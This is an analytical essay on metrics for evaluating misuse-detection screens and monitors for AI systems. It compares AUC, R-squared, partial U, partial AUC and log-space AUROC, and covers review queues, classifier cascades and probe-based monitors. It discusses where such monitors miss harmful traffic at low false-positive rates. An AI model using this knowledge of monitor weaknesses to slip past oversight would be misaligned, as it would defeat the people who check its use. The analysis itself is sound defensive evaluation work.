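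For a screen with one threshold, R-squared is the square of a measure used in machine learning, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the screen's yes-or-no verdicts and the truth. Chicco and Jurman (2023) favour this coefficient in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. The coefficient is 0.24 for Screen A and 0.03 for Screen B.

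However, R-squared is tiny even for good screens. The five-bin screen has an AUC of 0.972 but an R-squared of only 0.034. For R-squared to reach 0.5 at this prevalence, a screen with 90% recall would need a precision of about 56%, which means an FPR of about 0.007%. A reader used to R-squared values in other fields could easily dismiss a valuable screen.

R-squared also depends heavily on prevalence. Screen A's R-squared is 0.006 if 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful and 0.36 if 1 in 1,000 is. Prevalence can even change which of two screens scores higher. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, Screen A has an R-squared of 0.66 and Screen B has 0.67. An evaluator who calculated R-squared from this test set without correcting for prevalence would pick the wrong screen, just as with AUC.

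For the same reason, R-squared can't be compared across settings. Pepe and colleagues (2010) compare two models of an event that happens to 10% of people. The better model has an R-squared of 0.058, almost the same as Screen A's, but its AUC is 0.705, and at a risk threshold of 20% it identifies 26% of cases, compared with Screen A's 80%. The weaker model has an AUC of 0.601 and identifies 2% of cases. Pepe and colleagues conclude that neither AUC nor R-squared relates directly to finding people at high risk. They would give both less prominence and report the shares of cases, controls and the whole population above a few risk thresholds.

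Versions of R-squared that agree for true risks can disagree for the scores of a miscalibrated classifier. Suppose Screen A outputs 1 for every flagged exchange and 0 for every other. One version, the difference in mean score between harmful and harmless exchanges, is then 0.80. Another version compares the squared errors of the scores with those of a model that gives everyone a risk of ρ. By that version Screen A gets −9.2, because it gives 1,000 harmless exchanges a risk of 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call the first version improper, because wrong probabilities can give a higher expected value than the correct ones. The squared-error version does not have this fault. An evaluator who reports R-squared should therefore use recalibrated risks or the squared-error version, and say which.

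The biggest problem is sampling error. In a test set with 2,000 harmless exchanges, about two would reach Screen A's threshold. If recall is exactly 80%, the estimated R-squared would be 0.11 with one such exchange, 0.059 with two and 0.031 with four. About one test set in seven would contain none, which would raise the estimate to 0.80. The estimated AUC would stay between 0.899 and 0.900 in all these cases.

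### Estimating the indices from case-control samples

The simulation in which Wei and colleagues found R-squared so badly overestimated covered all four indices. Four genetic variants influenced the disease, and the strength of their combined effect differed across the four disease models. For every index, Wei and colleagues also calculated a 95% confidence interval from each data set and checked how often it contained the true value, with and without isotonic regression. For the weakest disease model, the results were:

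| | Bias, unsmoothed | Coverage, unsmoothed | Bias, smoothed | Coverage, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global U | 2.5% | 93.4% | 1.4% | 92.3% |
| Total gain | 22.9% | 0% | 2.3% | 90.9% |
| Average entropy | 79.9% | 0% | 12.9% | 73.8% |
| R-squared | 198% | 0% | 35% | 60.8% |

Bias here is the gap between the average estimate and the true value, as a percentage of the true value. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be 95%. Stronger effects improved the estimates, but those of R-squared were still poor. In the strongest model, they were 40% too high on average without smoothing, and coverage was below 7%. Smoothing cut the bias to 16% and raised coverage to 68%. Estimates of total gain were good in that model even without smoothing.

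R-squared, total gain and average entropy all count random scatter in the estimated risks as real spread. In the global U, these errors largely cancel because the order of the groups is set in advance. A group whose estimated risk is too low for its place reduces the total, and one whose estimated risk is too high increases it.

Wei and colleagues take these results as support for the global U. Given the identity, the results are evidence that AUC is easy to estimate from case-control data, but they don't show that it measures the right thing. The simulation was also easier than a misuse screen would be, since its prevalence of 1.6% was 160 times as high as 1 in 10,000. If harm were rarer, the global U would be just as accurate with samples of the same size, but R-squared would depend even more on a few high-scoring harmless cases.

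The lesson from the study of nicotine dependence is similar. From 44 candidate predictors, Wei and colleagues' procedure selected income, physical trauma and one genetic variant. Larger models that added predictors to these three overfitted. On the new sample, the global U was 0.115 with three predictors, 0.112 with five and 0.0385 with seven. R-squared, total gain and average entropy all kept rising as predictors were added, so an analyst who relied on any of these measures would have chosen the seven-predictor model, the worst of the three.

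Checking AUC would have revealed the problem here, because its margin over 0.5 is proportional to the global U and so fell by two-thirds between three and seven predictors. The other indices probably rose because each added predictor split the sample into more, smaller groups, whose estimated risks varied more. A misuse screen with one score and a few wide bins would mostly avoid this, except in the top bin, which has few harmless cases wherever the evaluator sets the boundaries.

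### The case for keeping AUC

A developer who is still building a screen may not know how common harm will be, or whether a flag will block a user or only be logged. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for this situation, since it can be computed without knowing either. They define a mistake as a harmful case ranked immediately below a harmless one, and prove that correcting any mistake raises AUC by the same amount. They argue that a developer who doesn't know how the screen will be deployed has no reason to value one correction over another.

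AUC is also stable. On a test set with 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless exchanges, the 95% interval for Screen A's AUC would extend about 0.03 either side of the estimate. Minus and colleagues tested whether rarity makes AUC unreliable, using event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84% and training sets of 5,000 to a million visits. AUC's bias depended on the number of events, not their rate, and was effectively zero from about 1,800 events. Recall behaved the same way, while precision and accuracy also depended on the rate. The figure of 1,800 reflects the difficulty of fitting models with 149 predictors as well as the difficulty of measuring their performance. For a screen that is already trained, the sample AUC is unbiased whatever the size of the test set, and a larger set only reduces its random error.

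But a stable estimate is of little use if the quantity is only weakly related to the operator's problem. The AUCs of Screens A and B differ by 0.01, which is well within the sampling error on that test set. With 200 harmful exchanges, the difference between their recalls at a fixed threshold, 80% and 10%, would be unmistakable, but the test set could not provide a precise estimate of the FPR at that threshold.

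Many authors make the stronger complaint that AUC is misleading whenever one class is rare. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, warns that the abundant class may dominate AUC. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

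The complaint is wrong as a statement about the value of AUC. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers on data sets of 10,000 cases in which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Each classifier's AUC stayed constant, while its AUPRC changed drastically, even after subtracting or dividing by the score of a random classifier. Van Calster and colleagues likewise see "no grounds to call AUROC [AUC] misleading", but they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the outcome is rare or common. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violence, illustrates why: with an AUC of about 0.70, the precision of a high-risk label might be 70% when half of people have the outcome and 10% when 3% do.

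Advocates of AUPRC are nevertheless right that it emphasizes the top of the ranking, which matters for a misuse screen. McDermott and colleagues show that AUPRC, like AUC, averages FPRs over the harmful cases, but it divides each FPR by the flag rate at that threshold, so a false positive near the top counts far more than one in the middle. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, Screen A has an AUPRC of 0.059 and Screen B 0.0016. Even on a balanced test set, A leads by 0.93 to 0.87. AUPRC ranks the two screens correctly because of this weighting, and the rarity of harm only enlarges the difference.

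Richardson and colleagues' finding that AUC stays constant when harmless cases are added holds only if the new cases have the same spread of scores as the old ones. *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric* (Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich, 2019) examines maps of where species live, for which an analyst can add any amount of land far outside a species' range. Adding these easy negatives raises AUC but leaves AUPRC unchanged. Richardson and colleagues reproduced the effect and replied that AUC should rise because the problem had become easier. For a misuse screen, however, this rise does not mean better performance. If an evaluator adds nine school-mathematics questions for every harmless exchange in the test set, and all of them score below every harmful exchange, an AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.99, but the number of false flags per harmful exchange caught does not change.

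When a screen covers several kinds of harm, tuning it by AUPRC can favor the more common ones. McDermott and colleagues prove, under strict assumptions about calibration, that the correction that most improves AUPRC will tend to be in the group where positives are more common. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, using AUPRC to choose among random changes to the scores lowered the AUC of the 1% group. On four real data sets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew as the prevalences diverged. A developer who used AUPRC to tune one screen for both fraud and biological weapons might improve it mainly on fraud.

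McDermott and colleagues advise using AUC when missed cases do great harm, as in early cancer screening, and AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not at stake. They reason that when misses are so harmful, users will set a low threshold, so mistakes at low scores matter most. Misses can also do extreme harm in misuse screening, but an operator who can review only a thousand of a million mostly harmless exchanges cannot set a low threshold, so this argument for AUC does not apply.

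Richardson and colleagues concede that full AUC cannot separate classifiers whose ROC curves cross. They simulated two classifiers, one that does well at the highest scores and one that does badly there. From the score distributions they used, both have an AUC of exactly 0.8, but at an FPR of 0.1% the first catches 18% of positives and the second 0.4%. To address this, they keep the ROC curve but measure only the area under it up to a chosen FPR. They set the limit at 10%, following practice in their own field of immunology. That is a hundred times the FPR that the operator of Screen A or B can tolerate.

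## The partial predictiveness U and what it measures

Wei and colleagues also propose a tail index, but theirs uses part of the predictiveness curve instead of part of the ROC curve. Their partial predictiveness U compares the risks of pairs of cases within a chosen range, such as the riskiest tenth. Dividing the index by its largest possible value gives a measure of how well the screen ranks cases inside the range. This normalized index does not measure how many harmful cases reached the range.

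### Definition and purpose

Write r(y) for the risk at position y on the horizontal axis of the predictiveness curve. For a range that runs from u to v, the partial U is

U_pt = 2 ∫ from u to v ∫ from u to y [r(y) − r(x)] dx dy

For the riskiest tenth, u is 0.9 and v is 1. Setting u to 0 and v to 1 gives the global U. When the curve is a step function, the double integral becomes the sum of p_i p_j (r_i − r_j) over pairs of groups inside the range.

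Wei and colleagues base their argument for the index on genetics. A rare variant may barely change risk across a population because so few people carry it, yet those carriers may make up much of the group at highest risk. A set of variants with a low global U may therefore still be useful.

The argument also applies to a misuse screen. Suppose a developer adds a detector for an unusual way of disguising requests, and 5 of 100 harmful exchanges move from the 90th percentile of harmless scores to the top. AUC rises by only 0.005, which most evaluators would ignore. But an operator who acts on the top 0.1% of traffic now catches five more harmful exchanges.

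### The rare-variant simulation

Wei and colleagues tested the index on three simulated disease models, each with two common and two rare variants. The common variants had the same moderate effect in all three models, while the effect of the rare variants increased from moderate to high across the models. For each model they drew 1,000 data sets and estimated both the global U and the partial U for the riskiest tenth.

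| Effect of rare variants | Moderate | Moderately high | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| True global U (standardised) | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| Equivalent AUC | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
| True partial U | 0.103 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
| Bias, global U | −32.6% | −24.7% | −20.0% |
| Coverage, global U | 32.3% | 64.8% | 83.3% |
| Bias, partial U | +26.4% | +3.3% | +1.4% |
| Coverage, partial U | 58.8% | 98.4% | 100% |

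The partial U tripled while AUC rose by about 0.01, so it responds to changes at the top that barely affect AUC. Wei and colleagues also conclude that the partial U is easier to estimate in this setting. They suggest this is because the top tenth held most of the information in all three models.

That second conclusion needs some care. The estimates of the global U were too low by about 0.01 in every model, so its percentage bias fell mainly because the true value rose. The partial U was too high by 0.027 in the first model, a larger error than the global U's, and its estimates varied about four times as much from one data set to the next. Their standard deviation in that model was 0.061 for a true value of 0.103, so in many data sets one could not have distinguished the index from zero. Coverage of 100% isn't ideal either, since 95% intervals that always contain the true value are wider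 than necessary.

The simulation also leaves open whether a higher partial U means a better screen. That depends on what the index measures inside the range.

### What the index reduces to

Suppose the range is the tail containing the top fraction f of traffic. Let m be the share of all traffic that is harmful and falls in this tail, so that m = ρ × recall. Let A be the AUC inside the tail, which is the chance that a random harmful case there scores above a random harmless one.

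The proof that turned the global U into AUC works here too. The tail's harmful and harmless shares of traffic, m and f − m, take the place of ρ and 1 − ρ, and A takes the place of AUC, so

U_pt = 2m(f − m)(2A − 1)

The first factor, m, grows with recall. The second, f − m, is the share of traffic that the screen wrongly flags. The third depends only on the order of cases within the tail.

Comparing this index between settings requires a scale from 0 to 1, which copying the global formula doesn't provide. The global U has the denominator 2ρ(1 − ρ), and replacing ρ with m, the harm in the range, gives 2m(1 − m). Dividing by this gives (2A − 1) × (f − m)/(1 − m), which can never exceed f. An index for the top tenth therefore couldn't exceed 0.1, or 0.2 without the factor of 2 in the denominator. Wei and colleagues' values of 0.243 and 0.312 are above both limits, which rules out both versions.

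For a given f and m, the true maximum is 2m(f − m), which occurs when every harmful case in the tail outranks every harmless one. Dividing by that gives

standardised U_pt = 2A − 1

Treating the tail as its own population, with average risk m/f, gives the same answer. The standardised partial U is therefore the AUC inside the tail on another scale, and it no longer includes recall.

On this scale, the simulated values of 0.103 and 0.312 correspond to an A of 0.55 and 0.66. On a curve sorted by risk, recall minus FPR never exceeds the standardised global U, so the global values limit the share of cases in the top tenth. With an FPR of at most 10%, recall was at most 13% in the first model and 15% in the third, while a random tenth of the population would hold 10% of cases. The partial U therefore tripled even though the top tenth held only slightly more cases than a random tenth in any of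 the models.

### Eighty catches score 0 and ten score 1

Ignoring recall can reverse the ranking of two screens. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and two screens each flag 1,000. Screen C flags 80 of the harmful exchanges but ranks its flags in random order. Screen D flags only 10 but ranks them all above its 990 false flags.

| | Screen C | Screen D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 80 | 10 |
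| Recall | 80% | 10% |
| Precision | 8% | 1% |
| AUC inside the tail (A) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standardised partial U | 0 | 1 |

If the operator blocks or reviews all 1,000 flags, their order doesn't matter and Screen C is eight times as good as Screen D. Yet the standardised partial U gives C the lowest score a screen can get without ranking worse than chance, and gives D the highest score possible.

A developer who tunes a screen to raise this index could make the screen worse. Suppose a screen flags 80 of 100 harmful exchanges, and 60 of those 80 score above all the false flags while the other 20 score below them all. A is 0.75 and the index is 0.5. If the developer lowers the scores of those 20 until harmless exchanges replace them in the tail, the index rises to 1 but recall falls from 80% to 60%.

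Clémençon and Vayatis (2007), in *Ranking the Best Instances*, identified this problem for a closely related quantity, the rate of wrongly ordered pairs within the top-scoring fraction. They point out that minimising it would only find the instances "that are the easiest to rank". Their own criterion, the local AUC, is the chance that a random harmful case lands in the tail and also scores above a random harmless case. A harmful case in the tail fails this test only if the harmless case is in the tail too and outranks it, so

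local AUC = recall × [1 − FPR × (1 − A)]

This ranks the screens correctly, giving Screen C 0.7996 and Screen D 0.1. But at an FPR of about 0.1%, the ranking inside the tail can change the result by at most about a thousandth of its value, so the local AUC is almost identical to recall. It would add more information beyond recall for a screen that flags a tenth of traffic.

There is some evidence that focusing on the highest-ranked instances matters when developers train a model as well as when they evaluate it. *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019) describes simulations in which methods that maximise AUC ranked the top instances worse than tree-based methods that can optimise the local AUC.

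### Leaving the index unstandardised

An analyst could keep recall in the index by skipping the division. When harm is much rarer than flags, f − m is nearly equal to f, and the unstandardised index is roughly proportional to recall × (2A − 1). Screen D then scores about 20 billionths. Screen C still scores 0 with its flags in random order, but it scores higher than D once its A exceeds 0.57, and it would score 147 billionths with perfect ranking.

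The unstandardised form fails when f is close to ρ. Since m(f − m) is largest when half the flags are correct, the index falls as precision rises above 50%. Suppose 100 exchanges are harmful, the operator flags 100, and the screen ranks its correct flags first. With 50 correct flags the index is 5 billionths, with 90 it is 1.8 billionths, and with all 100 it is 0. A perfect screen therefore gets the same score as a random one, because its tail contains no harmless exchanges to pair with the harmful ones. The standardised version doesn't help, because the maximum it divides by is also 0 and the ratio is undefined.

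### The choice of range

The index depends heavily on where the range begins. The screen with five score bins from earlier gives these values:

| Range | Recall | AUC inside the range | Standardised partial U |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100% | 0.972 | 0.94 |
| Riskiest 10% (bins 3 to 5) | 95% | 0.906 | 0.81 |
| Riskiest 2% (bins 4 and 5) | 85% | 0.828 | 0.66 |
| Riskiest 0.1% (bin 5) | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |

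The 0 in the last row follows from the binning, because a single bin has no internal order. An evaluator with the raw scores can rank exchanges within the bin, but the test set has only two harmless exchanges there, against 120 harmful ones. If the order inside the bin were random, the estimated index would have a standard deviation of 0.41, so values from about −0.8 to 0.8 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 46 harmless exchanges in the bin. Because only 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges lands there, the evaluator would need a random sample of about 46,000 harmless exchanges.

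Using a range wider than the flagged tail avoids part of this problem and can give a more useful comparison. Screens A and B, which AUC ranked in the wrong order, each gave all their flagged exchanges the same risk, so both have a partial U of 0 over the flagged tail alone. Over the riskiest tenth of traffic, A scores 0.97 and B scores 0.17, because most of the harm in A's top tenth is at the very top, while most of B's is spread out.

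The wider range therefore puts these two screens in the right order, but the partial U still doesn't measure recall. If the 90 harmful exchanges that Screen D misses all lie in the lower nine-tenths of traffic, D still scores 1 over the top tenth, ahead of Screen A.

### Giving more weight to high risks

Wei and colleagues suggest that, when the outcome has a severe impact, an analyst might replace the plain difference in risk with a kernel, or comparison function, that gives high-risk groups more weight, but they don't specify one.

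One simple kernel is the squared difference in risk between two exchanges. Its average over random pairs from the whole curve is twice the variance of risk, so dividing that average by 2ρ(1 − ρ) gives R-squared exactly. R-squared reflects the tail but is hard to estimate. It is 0.064 for Screen C and 0.10 for Screen D. D scores higher because its first ten flags are certain to be right.

Squaring doesn't help the partial index, though. Any kernel that equals zero when two risks are equal gives Screen C a score of 0 over its flagged tail, however heavily it weights high risks. To measure the amount of harm in the tail, the kernel has to depend on the level of risk as well as on differences. One kernel that would work takes the higher of the two risks. Its average is 8% for Screen C, where every flag has a risk of 8%. For Screen D the average is 1.99%, the chance that at least one of two random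 flags is among the ten harmful ones. C therefore scores about four times as high as D, rather than eight times, because this kernel still rewards D's ranking.

An evaluator who only wants to know the level of risk in the flagged tail doesn't need pairs, because the average risk there is the precision. At a fixed flag rate, precision and recall rank screens in the same order.

Another option is to weight harmful cases by rank, which requires no estimate of risk. Clémençon and Vayatis consider indices that sum a function of each harmful case's rank, with the function set to zero for ranks below the tail. They note that an index with smooth weights can no longer be interpreted as a probability, and that no theory yet covered the random processes that arise when such an index is used to choose a scoring rule. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite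 Ranking* (2021) later studied how to optimise this family of criteria.

None of these weights captures severity, because risk here is the probability that an exchange is harmful, not how great the harm would be. An exchange with a 5% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon may deserve attention before one with a 90% chance of being spam, but a kernel that favours high risks would give the spam more weight. If severity matters, the weight should depend on the type of harm.

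### Review queues

Ranking inside the tail does matter if reviewers start with the highest scores and may stop before the end. A reviewer who reads only the first 50 of 1,000 flags finds all 10 of the harmful exchanges flagged by Screen D, but only 4 on average with Screen C. The two screens yield the same number on average at 125 flags, and beyond that Screen C yields more.

If reviewers read the whole queue, the partial U also gives the average number of harmless exchanges they read before reaching a given harmful one, which is (1 − A) times the number of false flags. For Screen C, that number is 460, and it would fall to 92 if better ranking raised A to 0.9. With a higher index, reviewers therefore reach harmful exchanges sooner, which matters if harm continues until someone acts.

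Social networks have this problem on a large scale. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the cost of leaving a post in the queue as proportional to the views it collects while waiting, so the order of review strongly affects how much harmful content people see. A good order depends on more than risk. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes Meta's system, which ranks posts by a review value based on predicted views, predicted severity and review time, and gives the highest-ranked post to the next free reviewer. *QUEST* (2021) simulates moderation queues and tests formulas that combine classifier probabilities with review deadlines.

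Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, measured the difference this can make, using answers from language models in place of harmful content. Their review-value queue gave priority to answers that were important, easy to check, possible to correct and likely to be wrong. On a benchmark of 720 items, with capacity to review 20%, about 60% of wrong answers went unreviewed whether the queue was ordered by risk or by review value. But the share still wrong after repairs was 88% when ordered by risk and 72% when ordered by review value. A partial U based on risk could not have shown that improvement.

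AI developers also prioritise cases for review. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* says the company will "raise, prioritise, and queue human reviews". *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such process at Anthropic. A language model summarises individual exchanges, then summarises those summaries to show a user's overall pattern of activity, and assigns each pattern to a harm tier. The tier helps determine what people review. With only a few tiers, many cases tie, and the partial U counts each tie between a harmful and a harmless case as half right. The index would therefore be low for a queue in which most cases share a tier, even if every tier was correct on average.

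Order matters much less when reviewers read everything promptly. In the search of past exchanges that The Next Web reported, Anthropic's staff read all 62 transcripts that remained after exclusions, so a different order would have led to the same findings. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) reports how Reddit moderators said they work through their queues. Some said the order didn't matter as long as they dealt with every item, while others started with reports from users or with the most severe cases.

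The partial U is an imperfect guide even when reviewers read only part of the queue, because it weights every pair in the tail equally. Suppose 80 of 1,000 flags are harmful, with 40 at the very top and 40 at the very bottom. A is 0.5 and the index is 0, the same as for a random order. But a reviewer who reads the first 100 flags finds 40 harmful exchanges, compared with an average of 8 in a random order. If the evaluator knows how many flags reviewers will read, counting the harmful ones among those flags is simpler and more accurate.

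### The second stage of a cascade

In a cascade, a low-compute first screen selects which exchanges go to a slower, more accurate one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies that run probes before a language-model classifier. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first stage sends about 10% of traffic to the next.

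The second screen doesn't receive the other 90%, so its AUC over all traffic matters little. The relevant AUC is the one on the exchanges it does receive. This is the quantity A, except that the first screen sets the range and the second ranks the cases within it. Ignoring the first screen's recall is appropriate here, because the second screen cannot recover anything the first one missed.

That makes A reasonable for comparing two second stages behind the same first stage, but not for comparing whole cascades. Suppose one first stage passes on 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and another passes on only the 50 most obvious. The second stage will probably have a higher A behind the weaker first stage, because the difficult cases are gone, but that cascade can catch at most half of the harmful exchanges. An evaluator has to multiply the recall of the two stages to see this. For training, Clémençon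 and Vayatis similarly advise against first estimating which cases belong at the top and then optimising an ordinary AUC among them. They recommend a single criterion that covers both finding the top cases and ranking them.

Harm may also remain rare after the first stage. If the second screen receives 100,000 exchanges and 95 are harmful, prevalence there is only about 0.1%. If the operator can act on 1,000 of the 100,000, only the first hundredth of the second screen's ROC curve matters, and A has the same weakness that AUC had for all traffic.

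The range can be anywhere on the curve. *CT0* (2026) presents a security model with a fast classifier and a slower judge, and describes a cascade that sends the judge only requests the classifier scores between 0.3 and 0.7. In a test with 300 harmful and 210 harmless requests, 129 fell in this band. The decomposition holds for any band, with f as the share of traffic inside it and m as the harm it contains. A low partial U for the fast classifier would be a reason to use the judge, because the classifier's scores would separate harmful from harmless requests poorly within the band. If the index were high, a better threshold inside the band might replace much of the judge's use and require less computation.

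## Other summaries of the flagged tail

The standardised partial U leaves out recall, but nearly all the other tail summaries include it. If an operator flags a fixed share of traffic, the proportion of cases followed, the enrichment factor and, if the risks are calibrated, partial total gain all measure recall on different scales. Partial AUC, log-space AUROC and BEDROC also depend on how the screen orders cases within a range. Screens A and B illustrate the differences well because A catches 80% of harm at an FPR of 0.1% and B catches only 10%, although B has the higher AUC.

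### Recall at a fixed FPR or flag rate

The simplest summary is recall at the highest FPR the operator can accept. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes that recall at a low FPR such as 1% can matter more than AUC when monitoring is costly.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for language-model agents, shows that a monitor can have a high AUC and still miss many positives when the FPR is limited. One monitor, which combined activations with observable features, had an AUC of 0.957 on one data set, but its recall was 64% under a 5% limit on the FPR and 74% under a 10% limit. The study had required at least 80% at both limits. On a second data set, the AUC was 0.935 and the recalls were 72% and 78%.

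The result also depends on how the threshold is set. An evaluator can read recall at exactly 5% FPR off the test set's ROC curve, but an operator has to choose a threshold on earlier data and accept whatever FPR follows. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested thresholds set for a 5% FPR limit on requests unlike those seen before. The monitor with only observable features had an FPR of 3.3% and a recall of 62%. The monitor with only activations had an FPR of 1.8% and a recall of 71%, so it caught more harm with about half the false flags. Under the 10% limit, the first monitor's FPR was 10.5%, slightly over the limit. Recall can also miss its target. Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold to give a recurrent neural network 80% recall, but it reached 68% on the test set.

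An operator with a fixed review budget would rather fix the flag rate. Pfeiffer and Gail, in *Two Criteria for Evaluating Risk Prediction Models*, define two measures for this, which they illustrate with a model of colorectal cancer risk:

- The proportion of cases followed, PCF(q), is the share of future cases found among the fraction q of people at highest risk. For a misuse screen, it is recall at a flag rate of q.
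- The proportion needed to follow, PNF(p), is the fraction of the population, starting from the highest risk, that a programme must follow to include a share p of cases. For a misuse screen, it is the flag rate needed for a recall of p.

PCF(q) is 1 minus the height of the Lorenz curve at 1 − q, and PNF reads the same curve in the other direction.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| PCF, top 0.1% of traffic | 74% | 9.9% |
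| PCF, top 1% of traffic | 80% | 14% |
| PNF for 80% recall | 0.11% | 15.6% |
| PNF for 90% recall | 50% | 17.8% |

Screen A's first figure is 74% rather than 80% because the exchanges it flags at 0.1% FPR make up 0.108% of traffic, slightly more than the budget. The last two rows show how much PNF depends on the recall target. For 80% recall, A flags about 1,100 of every million exchanges and B about 156,000. For 90%, A flags half of all traffic and B less than a fifth. PNF is a good measure for an operator who has to catch a set share of harm, but it can make a screen look useless when the target is slightly above the recall that the screen can reach with few flags.

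Chemists use the same quantities in virtual screening, in which a computer program ranks a library of molecules so that a laboratory can test the most promising ones. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) plots the share of active molecules found against the share of the library tested, which is PCF under another name. Dividing by the share tested gives the enrichment factor:

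enrichment factor = recall / f = precision / ρ

In the top 0.1% of traffic, the enrichment factor is 741 for Screen A and 99 for Screen B. A perfect screen would score 1,000.

The usual way to estimate enrichment is to count the active molecules at the top of a test set. This caps the result at 1 divided by the share of actives in the set, so on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, no screen could score above 2. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) avoids this cap with a "Bayes enrichment factor" based on recall divided by flag rate. An evaluator could calculate this for a misuse screen by measuring recall on harmful exchanges and the flag rate on a random sample of traffic. If a threshold caught 160 of 200 harmful exchanges and flagged 108 of 100,000 randomly sampled ones, the enrichment factor would be 0.8/0.00108,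 or 741. The traffic sample needs no labels, and the evaluator needs a value for ρ only to convert the result into precision. Because the estimate is a ratio, it is somewhat biased, and it is noisy when few sampled exchanges cross the threshold.

### Partial AUC

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between two FPRs, usually 0 and a limit α. Dividing it by α gives the average recall over that range. If the limit is the FPR at which the operator works, this average has a simple form:

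partial AUC / α = recall × A

Here A is the AUC inside the flagged tail, the quantity that the standardised partial U isolates. Screens A and B each give all their flagged exchanges the same risk, so A is 0.5 for both, and their average recalls up to 0.1% FPR are 0.40 and 0.05. Partial AUC also ranks Screens C and D correctly, at 0.40 and 0.10, where the partial U had reversed them. But order within the tail can still outweigh recall. A screen that caught 45% of harm and ranked all of it above the false flags would score 0.45. It would beat Screen C, which catches 80% but ranks it randomly among its false flags, even though an operator who acts on every flag should prefer C.

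Evaluators often rescale partial AUC so that chance scores 0.5 and a perfect screen 1, as AUC does. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses this form with α = 0.1:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (area − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

The term α²/2 is the area under the diagonal, which is the ROC curve of an uninformative screen. Screen A scores 0.90 and Screen B 0.64. The study computes the area by drawing straight lines between the observed points of the ROC curve, which can overstate the performance of a screen with coarse scores. In one of the study's methods, a language model gives each piece of text a whole-number score from 0 to 100, so many cases tie. An operator could reach the points along a straight line only by flagging some of the tied cases at random. Otherwise, the operator would leave part of the false-positive budget unused.

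The 10% limit, which Richardson and colleagues also used, is a bigger problem when the operator can accept only a 0.1% FPR. Suppose Screen E matches Screen B up to 0.1% FPR, where both have 10% recall, but Screen E's recall then rises in a straight line to 100% at 1% FPR.

| | Screen A | Screen B | Screen E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.995 |
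| Standardised partial AUC, up to 10% FPR | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% FPR | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| BEDROC, α = 80.5 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Partial AUC ranks E above A. This ranking is right for an operator who can accept an FPR of 1%, where E catches everything, but not for one who can accept only 0.1%.

The choice between a range and a single point can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes the statistician McClish's analysis of CT scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

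Carrington and colleagues object that partial AUC treats positives and negatives differently, since it averages recall over a range of FPRs but has no matching average over the negatives. Their concordant partial AUC is half the sum of the usual area and the area to the right of the same piece of curve. For a range that starts at zero, this equals partial AUC plus half of recall × (1 − α). When harm is rare and α is tiny, the result is almost exactly half of recall (0.40 for Screen A and 0.05 for Screen B), so the symmetric measure adds very little to recall itself. Their normalised version gives A 0.999 and B 0.990, which nearly hides an eightfold difference in recall.

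### Log-space AUROC and Anthropic's cheap monitors

Log-space AUROC gives more weight to low FPRs by plotting the FPR on a logarithmic axis. Anthropic researchers used it in 2025 to compare inexpensive ways of detecting requests for help with biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give two reasons for choosing it. They consider ordinary AUC unreliable at the low FPRs that production use requires, and recall at a single FPR too noisy. They measured FPRs from 0.1% to 10%. With a and b for those limits, and the area scaled so that a perfect screen scores 1, the formula is

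log-space AUROC = [1 / ln(b/a)] × ∫ from a to b of recall(u)/u du

The same number is also an average over harmful exchanges. An exchange scores 1 if the screen can catch it at an FPR of 0.1% or less, 0.5 if catching it takes an FPR of 1%, and 0 if it takes 10% or more. Half the weight falls between 0.1% and 1%, compared with 9% in a partial AUC up to 10%. This extra weight puts Screen A ahead of Screen E.

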